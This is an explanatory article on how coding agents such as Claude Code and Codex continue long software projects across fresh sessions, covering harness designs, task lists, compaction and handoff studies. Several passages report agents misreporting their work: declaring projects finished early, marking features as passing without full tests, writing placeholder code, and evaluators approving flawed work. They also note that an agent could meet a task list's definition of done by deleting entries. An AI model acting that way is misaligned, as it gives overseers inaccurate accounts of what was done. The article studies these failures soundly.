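# How coding agents resume long software projects from repository state across fresh sessions

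## What does a coding agent know when a new session begins?

A coding agent is a program that does software work by repeatedly calling a large language model and carrying out the actions the model requests. Two of the best known are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which both read a project's files, run commands and change code. Anthropic contrasts this with a chat assistant, which only responds with text that a person must then apply.

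Since 2025, developers have used coding agents on projects too long for one conversation with a model by running many sessions in a row. A session is one run of an agent, with a single conversation that starts empty and lasts until the agent stops or something ends it. Each new session picks up the project from the code, tests, saved changes and sometimes notes that earlier sessions left on disk.

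### The agent loop and the context window

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle at the centre of an agent, in which a program assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as running a command. If it requests a tool call, the program executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final answer. In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a model told to fix failing tests runs them, reads the errors, finds and reads the relevant files, edits them and runs the tests again. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, starts and stops sessions and decides what the model sees.

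Codex sends the whole conversation again with every request, so the prompt grows with each file the model reads and each command it runs. The prompt must fit in the context window, which is the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) a model can handle in one call. Several current Claude models have a window of one million tokens, according to Anthropic's *Explore the context window*.

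Even a million-token context window fills quickly. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Explore the context window* gives representative numbers for one small repair, a login bug. The request takes 45 tokens and reading four files takes 6,900. With searching, editing, testing and a summary, the repair adds about 11,800 tokens to the conversation. At that rate, about 16 repairs fill a window of 200,000 tokens, and about 84 fill a window of a million.

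Performance also tends to drop before the window is full. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) calls the point where it becomes unacceptable the effective context window, which is often much smaller than the official one. *Long-running Agents* (Osmani, 2026) expects that a 24-hour run will not fit in any currently planned window, and cites an Anthropic announcement of more than 30 hours of autonomous coding in internal tests. Osmani also repeats Anthropic's comparison to engineers who work on a project in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the shift before.

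### What a project folder holds

A repository is a project folder and the record of its past changes, kept by a version-control program, usually Git. A commit is one saved set of changes with a short message describing it. The commit history, or log, is the sequence of all commits, and anyone can use it to recover an earlier version of the project. A test suite is a set of small programs that run the project's code and check the results against the expected ones.

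Repository state is everything in the project folder at a given moment, including code, tests, documents, commit history and uncommitted edits. If a session stops partway through a change, the unfinished change stays in the folder.

### Three ways to carry on

When a window fills up or a run ends, work can continue in a fresh session, in a resumed session or through compaction.

A coding agent starts a fresh session with an empty conversation, even though earlier sessions have worked on the repository. It can learn about the project's past only from files, Git or the text that its harness supplies.

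A resumed session continues an earlier conversation. Claude Code writes each message, tool call and result to a file on the user's machine, and on request it reopens that file and appends to it. According to Anthropic's *Work with sessions*, the agent then has the files it already read, the analysis it performed and the decisions it made. The conversation is stored separately from the repository, so if someone switches the project to another branch (a parallel version of the code), the agent sees the new files but the conversation stays the same.

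Compaction replaces a long conversation with a shorter summary, and the same agent continues from it. Claude Code does this automatically as the context window fills. The summary keeps the user's requests and key pieces of code, but Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter list of items, one of them encrypted, so a person cannot read everything the agent carries forward.

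The harness usually stores the full transcript, but the model no longer receives it after compaction. Tirmazi and colleagues attribute this to cost. Summarizing an 800,000-token history in 100,000 tokens would cost $13 at the prices of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, and generating the output alone would take about 26 minutes. The agent would have to repeat this at every query, so each later compaction starts from the previous summary. Osmani reports that Anthropic found summaries insufficient for very long jobs and switched to full restarts from a structured handoff file.

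### What is in the window and what is only on disk

Before the model takes its first action in a new session, the harness fills part of the context window. In Anthropic's sample session, the window holds about 7,850 tokens before the user types anything. The model sees other parts of the project only if it reads them during the session. The table lists what Claude Code loads at startup, according to Anthropic's documentation, and what Codex loads, according to Bolin and OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*.

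| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt (the harness maker's standing instructions) and tools | Loads first | Loads first, followed by a message on permissions |
| Instruction file | CLAUDE.md, or AGENTS.md in its place, from the working folder and the folders above it | AGENTS.md, from the project root down to the working folder, up to 32 KiB in total by default |
| Notes the agent saved earlier | First 200 lines or 25 KB of an index file, MEMORY.md | None in Bolin's list |
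| Surroundings | Working folder, platform, shell, Git branch, status and recent commits | Working folder and shell |
| Task prompt | Loads last | Loads last |
| Code, tests, older commits, progress notes | Only if the session opens them | Only if the session opens them |

An instruction file contains instructions that the harness loads at the start of every session, but the model may not follow them. Claude Code delivers CLAUDE.md as a user message after the system prompt, and Anthropic describes its content as context that the model tries to follow but that is not enforced. If two instructions conflict, the model may pick one arbitrarily.

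Code is even less certain to reach the agent, because the agent must first find it. In the sample repair, the agent read four files. The rest of the repository could affect it only through one search result and the test output. A convention in a fifth file or a warning in an old commit would have had no effect on that session, however clearly it was written.

Users can change whether a file loads automatically at the start of a session. Claude Code loads a progress file at every start if CLAUDE.md imports it, but if CLAUDE.md only tells the model to read the file, the model may not open it. Claude Code loads instruction files in a subfolder once the session touches a file in that subfolder.

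### Work artifacts and explicit memory

The things that pass from one session to the next also differ in purpose. Work artifacts, such as code, tests and commits, are products of the work itself. Later sessions can read them and may use them in ways their writers never considered, for example by copying the style of a function written to sort invoices. Explicit memory is text or data that someone keeps to inform a later session, such as instruction files, summaries and memory stores. It also includes two kinds of file that matter a great deal in long projects. Progress notes record what each session did, what failed and what comes next, and task lists mark each required feature or step as done or not done.

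Claude Code's automatic memory follows nearly the same division. According to Anthropic, the agent saves the user's preferences, corrections, pointers to outside information, and project decisions that it cannot derive from the code or the Git history. It skips architecture, file paths and debugging fixes, because a later session can work those out from the repository. The notes mainly supply the reasons that the artifacts lack. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Precedent or Intent?* that existing code shows what earlier developers chose but rarely why. Their example is a chain of if-else statements where a lookup table would also work. The code looks the same whether an old requirement forced that choice or a developer preferred it.

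A commit is a product of the work, but its message is written for whoever reads the log later, and an agent can use it to leave notes for future sessions. Claude Code loads recent commits at startup, along with the instruction file, but the code those commits changed stays on disk until the session opens it. An experiment that removes the agent's separate notes but keeps the commit log therefore doesn't remove all deliberate communication between sessions.

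*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, argues that memory is too narrow a category for what persists, which includes task ledgers, permissions, records of where information came from, and effects on the outside world. It contrasts agents that depend on such state with episodic agents, which discard what they learned when the task ends. A coding agent in a fresh session has lost its earlier conversation, as an episodic agent would, but its next action still depends on what earlier sessions did to the files.

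### Three choices that an artifact can steer

The agent first has to choose what to work on. A failing test, a half-written function or an unchecked item in a task list can each lead it to a particular task.

A session must also choose how to do the work. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a web service that returns a task's ID. The service can send the ID as a number, 1, or as text, "1", and both satisfy the functional requirement. A way of doing something that the repository's code already uses, such as sending IDs as numbers, is a precedent, and a new session may follow it or depart from it.

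The agent also has to choose when to stop. Osmani reports that models asked whether they have finished say yes more often than they should. The agent can check that answer against test results and a list of completion criteria. Some harnesses take over part of the first and third choices, for example by restarting the agent with the next unfinished item on a list.

### Two experimental designs

To measure how much files steer a session, researchers have to separate the files' effect from that of the prompt and the model's own habits. One way is to hold the repository fixed and vary what the new session is told about earlier work. *Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) did this with 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from software projects, each with official tests. A predecessor agent began each task, and the researchers interrupted it at up to three points: after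 its first edit to the source code, after the next test or build result, and after its first edit in response to a failure. These interruptions produced 181 frozen repositories.

A second agent, the successor, then took over from each frozen state under four conditions. It always received the original task and the same files. In one condition it received nothing else. In the other three it also received the predecessor's complete event log, a free-form summary, or structured notes with fixed fields such as changed files, test evidence and uncertainty. Three successor models were tested, for a total of 2,172 runs. KC and Budathoki checked whether the official tests passed and counted the successor's actions, its tool results and the tokens it consumed.

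Because the files are identical across the four conditions, any consistent difference between conditions comes from the added text. The condition with files alone shows how much of the predecessor's progress a successor can recover from the repository. The files don't record which tests the predecessor ran, what failed, or why it made a given edit. The design cannot show which features of the code influenced the successor, since the code never varies at a given handoff point.

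For that, researchers have to hold the task fixed and vary the repository instead. Zhu and colleagues built a small Python web service with six endpoints (addresses where the service answers requests) and asked agents to add another. Hidden tests accepted either of two implementations, such as the number or the text in the example above, and the researchers tested six such pairs. They first removed all six endpoints to learn which implementation each agent prefers by default. Then they restored the endpoints and rewrote only the detail under study, in some files but not others. Because the task and tests stayed the same, a shift in the agent's choice must come from the code. The whole study, including a check on four open-source repositories, ran 5,625 trials with four agents.

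This design has two limitations. While the researchers varied the code, the task description told the agent to follow existing conventions, so the results measure how strongly precedent influences an agent that has a general instruction to respect it. The researchers also built the repository themselves, so the experiment only imitates what a predecessor might leave behind. The last stage of the study uses the other design. In that stage, the researchers made every endpoint conflict with a chosen implementation and varied the written guidance.

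The two experiments don't cover all three choices. The web-service study examines how to do the work. The takeover study partly addresses when to stop, because in 61 of its 181 cases the frozen repository already passed the official tests and the successor only had to keep it passing. Both studies give the agent its task in the prompt, so evidence on how a session picks its next piece of work has to come from harnesses that let the agent choose.

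## How does a new session decide what to do next and when to stop?

When a project runs over dozens of sessions, the harness usually sends the same general prompt each time, and the agent works out its specific task from the files. Two designs published in 2025 do this, one by Anthropic and one by the software engineer Geoffrey Huntley. Each also needs a way to tell when the work is finished.

### Anthropic's harness of November 2025

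Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes a simple setup that failed and the harness that replaced it. In the simple setup, Opus 4.5 ran in a loop across many context windows with only a short request to guide it, such as to build a clone of the chat website claude.ai. Opus 4.5 was then one of Anthropic's strongest coding models, but the result fell short of a production-quality web application.

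At the start of a project, the agent tended to attempt the whole application at once. It often ran out of context partway and left behind a half-built feature with no explanation. In the next session, the agent had to guess what had happened and spent much of its time getting the basic application to run again. Later, once several features worked, an agent starting a new session would see the progress and declare the job done.

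The replacement gives the first session a different opening user message from the later ones. Anthropic calls the first session an initializer agent and the later ones coding agents, but the system prompt, the tools and the rest of the harness are identical.

The first session sets up the project and leaves four things on disk:

- `init.sh`, a script that starts the application's development server
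- `feature_list.json`, a task list of everything the finished application should do
- `claude-progress.txt`, the progress notes
- a first Git commit, which shows what files the session added

The first session expands the user's short request into a task list of detailed requirements. For the claude.ai clone, this list had more than 200 entries. Each entry has a description, steps for checking it, and a `passes` field that starts as `false`. The entry for the "New Chat" button, for example, has five steps, from opening the main page to checking that the new conversation appears in the sidebar.

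Every later session receives the coding prompt and follows the same routine:

1. It checks which folder it is in, because it may edit only the files there.
2. It reads the progress notes and the recent Git log to see what earlier sessions did.
3. It reads the task list.
4. It runs `init.sh` and tests the application's basic functions. In the clone, it opens a new chat, sends a message and checks that a reply arrives. If something is broken, it repairs that first.
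5. It picks the most important feature that does not yet pass and builds only that one.
6. It tests the feature in a browser, as a user would, and then changes `passes` to `true`.
7. It commits the code with a descriptive message and adds a summary to the progress notes.

The agent runs the basic test before any new work because the previous session may have left the application broken. Anthropic expects that starting a new feature then would probably make the problem worse.

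According to the PyPI page for *autonomous coding*, a packaged version of Anthropic's example code, the first session takes several minutes to write 200 test cases, and each later session can take 5 to 15 minutes. At one feature per session, 200 features would take about 17 to 50 hours.

### Which failure each file answers

Anthropic's post matches the parts of the harness to four failures that its engineers observed.

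| Observed failure | What the first session leaves | What later sessions do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent declares the whole project finished too early | The task list, with every entry marked as failing | Read the list and choose one feature |
| The agent leaves bugs or undocumented progress behind | A Git repository and a progress file | Read the notes and the log, run a basic test, and end with a commit and an update |
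| The agent marks a feature as done too early | The task list, with steps for checking each entry | Test each feature carefully before changing its mark |
| The agent spends time working out how to run the application | `init.sh` | Read and run the script |

The task list also counters the agent's habit of attempting everything at once by breaking the request into pieces small enough for one session. The coding prompt adds an instruction to work on one feature at a time, which Anthropic found critical.

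The list is in JSON, a strict format for structured data, because the model was less likely to inappropriately change or overwrite a JSON file than a Markdown file, which is ordinary text with light formatting. The post doesn't explain why, but one possible reason is that updating a JSON entry means changing a single word, whereas an agent updating a page of prose can easily rephrase or condense the rest of it. The coding prompt also tells the agent to edit only the `passes` field and strongly warns against removing or rewriting tests. These rules matter because the list defines what "finished" means, and an agent could meet that definition by deleting entries. JSON doesn't prevent this, so the protection still depends on the model following its prompt.

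Without explicit prompting, the agent tested its changes with unit tests (which check small pieces of code) or direct requests to the server, but it sometimes failed to notice that a feature didn't work for the user. Anthropic reports that performance improved dramatically once the agent had a tool for operating a browser and instructions to test everything the way a person would. The agent still missed some bugs. It couldn't see the browser's built-in alert windows through that tool, and features that relied on them tended to have more bugs.

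All of this comes from Anthropic's internal experience with one kind of project, full-stack web applications. The post doesn't compare runs with and without each file, so it can't show how much each one contributed.

### The Ralph loop

Huntley had published a simpler design four months earlier, in July 2025. Huntley's *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"* names the technique after a character in *The Simpsons* and reduces it to one line of shell script:

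```
while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done
```

The script passes `PROMPT.md` to Claude Code, waits for the session to end, and then repeats. Every session starts with an empty conversation and the same prompt.

Huntley was using the loop to build a compiler and standard library for a new programming language called CURSED. His prompt told the agent to implement missing functionality, follow a file named `fix_plan.md`, and choose the most important thing. It also pointed to a folder of specifications. Huntley recommends creating these before the loop starts, by discussing the requirements at length with the model and then asking it to write one specification per file. Every session starts by loading the plan and the specifications.

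Huntley insists on one item per session. He works with about 170,000 tokens of usable context and wants each session to use as little of it as possible. He admits that reloading the specifications every time is wasteful, but he prefers that to a crowded context window.

Even with a task list, an agent that chooses its own work can build the same feature twice, because it searches the code to decide whether a feature exists and the search can miss it. Huntley's prompt therefore tells the agent to search before making changes and not to assume that an item is unimplemented. If duplicates still appear, he treats them as a sign that the instruction needs more work.

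In Anthropic's harness, the first session writes the task list and later sessions may change only the marks, whereas Huntley often throws his list away. When the plan runs out or goes off track, he runs the loop with a planning prompt, which tells the agent to compare the code with the specifications, look for placeholders and unfinished parts, and write a new list in order of priority. The prompt includes a warning that the current plan may be incorrect. The specifications stay fixed, so a mistake in them can persist for a long time. Huntley took a month to notice that his specification defined one keyword twice, for two opposing purposes, and the loop wasted a lot of time as a result.

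The Ralph loop can also treat unfinished work as done. Huntley found that Claude tends to write minimal or placeholder code, which he attributes to training that rewards code that compiles. His prompt uses capital letters to forbid placeholders. The model sometimes writes them anyway, so he runs more sessions to find them and add them to the list.

Huntley relies heavily on automated checks to reject bad code. After each change the agent runs the tests for the part it changed, and he considers a separate checking program essential for languages without strict type checking. He also has the agent write down why each test exists, because later sessions won't have that reasoning in their context. He finds these explanations help later sessions decide whether to delete a failing test, change it or repair the code.

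When the tests pass, the agent updates the plan and commits, and the script starts another session. The script has no stopping condition, so a person has to decide when the project is finished or has gone wrong. Huntley writes that users will sometimes wake up to code that doesn't compile, and must then choose between resetting to an earlier version and writing new prompts to rescue it. He is an enthusiast describing his own project, and he said its repository was full of garbage and temporary files.

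### Goal commands

According to Osmani, a developer can build a working long-running agent in an evening with a shell script and a JSON file. Products now also offer this loop through a goal command. The user states a goal once, and the harness keeps the agent working until the goal is met.

Anthropic's *Ralph Loop*, a plugin for Claude Code, uses a stop hook, which is code that the harness runs when the agent is about to end its session. The hook blocks the exit and sends the user's prompt again, while the changed files and Git history remain in place. Anthropic recommends the plugin for well-defined projects with clear success criteria.

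Despite its name, the plugin differs from Huntley's loop because its hook keeps the session from ending. The earlier conversation stays in the context window until compaction shortens it. The agent therefore has a record of its previous work in both the conversation and the repository, whereas an agent in Huntley's loop has only the repository. Huntley's page links to a video on why the plugin "isn't it".

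| | Anthropic's 2025 harness | Huntley's loop | Ralph Loop plugin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A setup prompt once, then the coding prompt for every session | The same prompt for every session, plus the plan and specifications | The user's prompt, sent again after every attempt to stop |
| Earlier conversation | Gone | Gone | Still in the window, in full or in summary |
| Left on disk for later work | Task list, progress notes, start script, code and commits | Specifications, plan, notes on running the project, code and commits | Code and commits, plus any notes the prompt asks for |
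| Next task | The most important entry that still fails | The item the agent judges most important | Whatever the agent finds unfinished in the original task |
| End of the project | Every entry passes | A person stops the loop | The task is complete |

The last row shows how much each design depends on correctly judging whether something is finished. Anthropic's harness splits this into hundreds of small judgements, and later sessions rely on the recorded result of each one.

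### A small project over three sessions

An invented example shows what happens when one of those marks is wrong. Suppose a user asks for a web page that records household expenses, and a harness like Anthropic's runs the project. The first session writes a task list with three entries, including this one:

```json
{
  "description": "A saved expense is still listed after a restart",
  "steps": [
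    "Add an expense of 12 euros",
    "Restart the server",
    "Open the page and check that the expense is listed"
  ],
  "passes": false
}
```

The other two entries require the page to show the total and let the user delete an expense. The table shows the project folder before the first session and after each of the three sessions.

| | Before session 1 | After session 1 | After session 2 | After session 3 |
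|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry: expense survives a restart | None | `false` | `true` (wrong) | `true` (wrong) |
| Entry: page shows the total | None | `false` | `false` | `true` |
| Entry: user can delete an expense | None | `false` | `false` | `false` |
| Progress notes | None | "Project set up. No features yet." | Adds "Expenses are saved. Next: total." | Adds "Total works. Next: delete." |
| Git log | None | 1 commit | 2 commits | 3 commits |
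| Code | None | Start script and an empty page | Server keeps expenses in memory | Page adds up the expenses held in memory |

Session 2 takes the first entry and writes a server that keeps the expenses in a variable, so they are lost when the server stops. The agent tests it by sending an expense and getting the same expense back, then changes the mark to `true` without carrying out the second step, restarting the server. It commits the code with the message "Save expenses" and writes its note.

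Session 3 starts with an empty conversation. The task list, notes and Git log all indicate that saving works, but session 2 based all three on the same incomplete test, so they don't independently confirm it. Session 3 starts the server, adds an expense and sees it on the page, so its basic test passes too. It moves on to the total, which it calculates from the expenses in memory. The total is correct, so the agent marks that entry as passing as well.

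If a fourth session then builds the delete button, every entry will be `true`, and the project will end with a program that loses all its data whenever the server restarts. The wrong mark removed storage from the list of next tasks. It also led session 3 to build a second feature on the faulty one, so a later repair may have to change both.

The correct information was in the folder the whole time, in the server's code, which never writes expenses to a file or database. Session 3 may have read that code while adding the total, but its task gave it no reason to question how expenses were stored. If its opening test had followed the listed steps, including the restart, the session would have found the expense missing. It could then have changed the mark back to `false` and repaired the storage before building on it.

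Repeating every listed step at the start of each session would catch this error, but on a list of 200 features it could take longer than the new work. A basic test is faster but catches only the failures it covers.

### Separating the builder from the judge

In a follow-up post in March 2026, Anthropic reported that agents asked to evaluate their own work tended to praise it confidently, even when a person could see it was mediocre. The problem was worst for design, where no test gives a yes-or-no answer, but agents also showed poor judgement on tasks with checkable results.

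Anthropic's engineer had a separate agent, the evaluator, judge the work. It operated the running application through a browser and graded the work against set criteria, each with a minimum score. If the work fell below any minimum, it went back to the builder with detailed feedback. Before the builder wrote any code for a stretch of work, the two agents exchanged files to agree on what "done" would mean. One agreement had 27 criteria. In the expenses example, such an agreement could have included the restart, and the evaluator would have had to carry it out.

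The evaluator was also too lenient at first. In early runs it tested superficially, and when it found real problems, it judged them minor and approved the work. The engineer read its logs and revised its prompt over several rounds before its grading seemed reasonable, and it still missed subtle bugs. He found tuning the evaluator much easier than making the builder critical of its own work.

He asked both a single agent and the full harness to build a program for making retro video games. In the single agent's version, the game characters didn't respond to the controls. The harness produced a playable game but cost more than 20 times as much. This was only one comparison, and the harness also had a third agent that expanded the request into a detailed plan, so the evaluator may not account for all of the improvement. With the later Opus 4.6, the evaluator was unnecessary for tasks the model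 could do reliably alone, but it still helped on harder parts.

Agents have also stopped early because they believed they were near their context limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 began wrapping up tasks for this reason, which was one reason Anthropic restarted agents from a handoff file. Its engineer dropped the restarts once Opus 4.5 had largely stopped doing this. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses the case to argue that a harness encodes assumptions about what a model can't do, and that these assumptions become outdated as models improve.

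### Early stopping on ProgramBench

To measure early stopping, researchers need a task in which the agent decides when to stop and an independent test shows how much was left to do. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a benchmark that provides both. The agent is given a working program and its documentation, and must write the source code for a program that behaves the same way. It can run the original on any input and compare the results with its own version's. Hidden tests then determine its score by comparing the two programs' output, exit codes (the numbers programs return to report success or failure) and the files they write.

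Yang and colleagues tested nine models, and none fully reproduced any program. The best model passed 95% of the tests on only 3% of the tasks.

*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) used ProgramBench to study when agents stop. Its main question was whether an agent does better when it can start subagents, separate agents with their own conversations that work on parts of the task. The comparison was a single agent that ran in Codex until it declared the task complete or reached a four-hour limit.

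One of the hard tasks is atlas, a tool for managing the structure of databases. A single agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stopped with a program that passed 47% of the hidden tests. The researchers then added a short instruction to the prompt, telling the agent to try the original program's commands, options and input formats before writing code, record the exact results, and check every recorded behaviour before finishing. With this instruction, the agent reached 75%. A run with subagents but without the added instruction reached 77%.

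The instruction makes the agent create a list of specific behaviours to check off, similar to Anthropic's task list. In Anthropic's first session, the agent has to write the list by imagining what a good chat application should do, whereas the agent rebuilding atlas can observe the correct behaviour.

However, Atlas is a favourable example. Lyu and colleagues repeated the experiment on sixteen hard ProgramBench tasks with three generations of the same model family. The table gives the average scores, how much the added instruction changed them, and the typical number of commands that compared the two programs by running them on the same input.

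| Model | Score alone | Average change with the instruction | Median change | Minutes before stopping alone | Comparison commands, alone and with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4% | +6.7 points | +1.3 points | 32 | 15.3 and 23.5 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.5% | +0.8 points | +2.5 points | 19 | 7 and 8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.5% | −1.5 points | −0.8 points | 67 | 19 and 10 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's median gain was 1.3 points and its average gain was 6.7, so a few tasks such as atlas account for most of the improvement. In the study's random sample of tasks, two runs of the same setup on the same task differed by about 7 points on average. The 28-point gain on atlas is well above that difference, but a typical gain on a single task is not.

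GPT-6.1 Sol reached 88% on atlas without the instruction, and subagents added only 2 points. On the sixteen tasks, it worked for 67 minutes on average before stopping, about twice as long as GPT-5.6 Sol. But GPT-6 Sol, the generation between them, stopped after only 19 minutes and scored about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic's Opus 5.5 also stopped early in a smaller set of runs on Claude Code. Working alone on atlas, it stopped after an hour at 81.7%. It reached 91.1% when the researchers kept it working for four hours, and 91.5% when they told it to examine the original program first. These figures, each from one run, suggest that newer models leave less undone when they stop, though still a noticeable amount.

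### Why the agents' checks passed

Lyu and colleagues read all 17 of GPT-5.6 Sol's single-agent runs on seven of the hard tasks to find out why the agents stopped. In every run, the agent stopped right after one of its own checks passed, but the checks were too narrow. On skeema, a database tool, the agent's tests never connected to a database. On gittype, a typing-practice program, the agent merged normal output and error messages before comparing the two programs, so it couldn't tell whether a message had appeared in the wrong place.

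Session 2 makes this error in the expenses example. The agent runs a test, gets a correct result and takes it as evidence for more than the test covered. Telling the agent to verify work before marking it as done doesn't remove the problem if the agent also chooses what to verify.

A feature that really worked can also break later. Some of the researchers' longer runs lost tests that they had passed, often because the agent edited code that every input goes through and the new code rejected valid inputs. In runs with subagents, Lyu and colleagues traced 15 losses to edits of this kind. In 14 of them, the agent had run its own tests after the edit, but none used an input that the edit rejected. For example, while rebuilding a compiler called solar, an agent added a check that rejected any string followed by a line break, which occurs in every import line. It then ran 27 tests, all on one-line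 programs. A `passes` field would have stayed `true` after such an edit, so the basic test at the start of each session in Anthropic's harness is useful even when every earlier mark was correct.

The benefit of examining the original program also depends on having one. NL2Repo, another benchmark of whole projects, provides only a written specification. GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower on all four hard tasks tested there when it was told to check every example in the specification. Most software projects are closer to NL2Repo, since they have no finished version to imitate. The original instruction also failed to raise GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on four hard ProgramBench tasks when the model ran in a different harness, DeepSeek's dsh.

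### Keeping an agent from stopping

A harness can also keep the agent from stopping. In some runs, Lyu and colleagues replied to every attempt to finish with a message giving the time remaining and telling the agent to keep comparing its program with the original. A goal command works similarly, but it ends the run when the task is judged complete rather than when time runs out.

More time didn't always lead to more progress. On delta, a tool for displaying differences between files, Opus 5.5 worked for eight hours, and its score stayed at 74.8% for almost five of them. In another run on delta, a resumed session of GPT-6.1 Sol spent its first hour checking only syntax highlighting, the one open item in its notes. Six hours later, its program still passed the same tests. Fresh sessions that started from the same code read the notes and the manual, tested a wider range of options, and got the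 program to pass 10 to 20 more tests within half an hour.

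## How much unfinished work can a new session recover from the files alone?

Anthropic's and Huntley's harnesses both leave written guidance for the next session. Two 2026 studies test how much an agent can recover from the files without such guidance. Both stop an agent partway through a SWE-bench Verified task and give the half-finished repository to another agent with no record of the work. One study gives the second agent almost no opportunity to make up for the missing information, while the other gives it plenty.

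### Cutting a run short and continuing from its files

*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) mainly measures how well a model can summarize an agent's conversation so that the agent can continue from the summary. One part of the study withholds the summary and leaves the agent only the files. It uses 96 coding tasks that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 solved in all three attempts. For each task, the researchers took one successful run and cut it once, after 25, 50 or 75% of its actions, which produced groups of 33, 31 and 32 tasks.

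The researchers rebuilt the project as it stood at the cut by replaying the run's earlier commands in order on a fresh copy of the original repository. This restored the edited files, installed packages and generated files. Claude Opus 4.8 then started from that state with only a system prompt and the task description. In one comparison condition, it started from the original repository with no history, and in the other, from the half-finished repository with a summary of the earlier work. Twelve models each served as the summarizer, and each summary was about a tenth as long as the history it replaced.

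| Where the agent started | Solved after a cut at 25% | Solved after a cut at 50% | Solved after a cut at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original repository, no history | 48.5% | 35.5% | 15.6% |
| Half-finished repository, no history | 66.7% | 58.1% | 71.9% |
| Half-finished repository and a summary (average of twelve summarizers) | 64.0% | 72.7% | 86.1% |

The earlier run's files raised the success rate by 18 percentage points at the 25% cut, 23 at the halfway cut and 56 at the 75% cut. The gain grew as more of the work was saved to files. Only 30% of the runs had edited a file by the 25% mark, compared with 71% by halfway and 88% by the 75% mark.

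Each column covers different tasks, so comparing figures within a column is more reliable than comparing them across a row. With about 32 tasks in a group, one task changes a figure by about 3 points, so the dip to 58.1% in the middle could easily be chance.

Adding a summary made no clear difference at the 25% cut. The average history was only 2,300 tokens by then and most runs hadn't edited anything, so the agent had little to rediscover. At the later cuts, the summary added 14 to 15 points. Summary quality also mattered. At the 25% cut, the success rate ranged from 51.5% with one model's summaries to 75.8% with another's.

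Part of the later gain may not come from the summary's content. Along with the summary, the harness gave agents a notice that the sandbox already contained earlier work and that they shouldn't reset it. According to Chen and colleagues, agents without a summary saw only the system prompt and the task, so they had to notice the half-finished edits themselves.

### What the action limit does to these figures

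Each continuation could take only as many actions as the original successful run had left. If a run took 20 actions and the researchers cut it at 75%, the next agent got 5. They set this limit so an agent couldn't make up for missing information by working longer.

Under this limit, a new agent starting from the half-finished repository has to keep up with the old one, while an agent starting from the original repository has to do the whole job in a quarter of the actions it originally took. The 15.6% therefore mostly reflects the limit, since the same model had solved all of these tasks in every attempt without it. The 56-point gap at the last cut is real, but it would be much smaller in a harness that let the new session work for as long as it needed.

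The action limit also lowers the other figures somewhat. It equals the exact length of one recorded run, so even an agent that kept its whole conversation could exceed it by taking a slightly longer route. Among the coding runs that continued from a summary and failed, 92% had used up all their actions, which suggests that most failed because they were too slow, not because they settled on a wrong answer.

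The runs were also short, averaging 19 rounds and 8,800 tokens, less than the single login repair in Anthropic's sample session, so no context window came close to full. A session that ends because its window has filled may have read dozens of files and abandoned several approaches, and the test can't measure how much of that history a new session would miss. It also covers only tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 solves reliably, which leaves out the harder work that takes many sessions.

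### A diagnosis that never reached the disk

The clearest predictor of success was whether the first run had changed a file before it was cut off. Agents given a summary solved 86.9% of the tasks where the first run had changed a file and 53.0% of the rest. Whether the first run had also run tests made almost no difference. This is a correlation, and tasks that allow an early edit may be easier.

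The task was to fix a bug in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. With a certain option, its `factor` function wrongly reduced (x − 1)(y − 1) to x − 1. The first run took 22 actions to trace the bug to a routine that differentiated with respect to the first variable only. It also found an existing helper function that differentiates with respect to any variable, which the repair needed. It hadn't yet changed any code when it was cut off.

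The repository was therefore the same as the original, and a session with only the files would have had to repeat the whole diagnosis. The researchers instead gave the next agent a summary and a limit of eight actions. All twelve summaries contained the correct diagnosis, but only eight named the helper function. Four of those eight led to a working repair within the limit. None of the four summaries that left out the function's name did, because the agent spent about half its actions finding the function again. In one of these runs, the agent changed only an import line in the code.

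Chen and colleagues ran the same comparison on web research, where the agent saves nothing to disk. Without any history, the agent answered 26.9% of the questions after a cut at 25% and only 7.4% after a cut at 75%. Giving it a summary raised the score by 26 to 27 percentage points at every cut. A coding task resembles web research until the first edit, because until then everything the agent has learned exists only in its conversation.

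### What a successor pays when it has time

In KC and Budathoki's takeover experiment, the successor agent had up to 500 steps and four hours, so it could look for information it lacked, and the missing information led mainly to extra work. The prompt also told every successor, including those given only the files, that a previous agent had worked in the repository and that the task might be solved, partly solved or wrongly solved.

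The predecessor in the main study was always Qwen3.6-27B. The three successors were the same Qwen model, Google's Gemma 4 31B and Mistral's Devstral Small 2. The table gives the median number of events and the share of the 181 takeovers that passed the official tests. An event is one action by the model or one result from a tool.

| Successor | | Files only | Full event log | Free-form notes | Structured notes |
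|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Events | 99 | 41 | 53 | 55 |
| | Solved | 46.4% | 52.5% | 51.4% | 50.8% |
| Gemma | Events | 49 | 21 | 33 | 39 |
| | Solved | 42.5% | 49.2% | 44.2% | 43.6% |
| Devstral | Events | 175 | 73 | 123 | 125 |
| | Solved | 34.3% | 49.2% | 43.6% | 44.8% |

With notes, a Qwen successor needed a little over half as many events as without them. The median number of tokens it processed fell from 1.63 million to 602,000 with free-form notes and 660,000 with structured notes. The model that wrote the notes was limited to 1,600 tokens for its answer. The notes lengthened the successor's first prompt from about 7,000 characters to about 10,000, while the full event log lengthened it to 87,000. These figures exclude the tokens used to write the notes, which required a model to read the predecessor's log once per handover.

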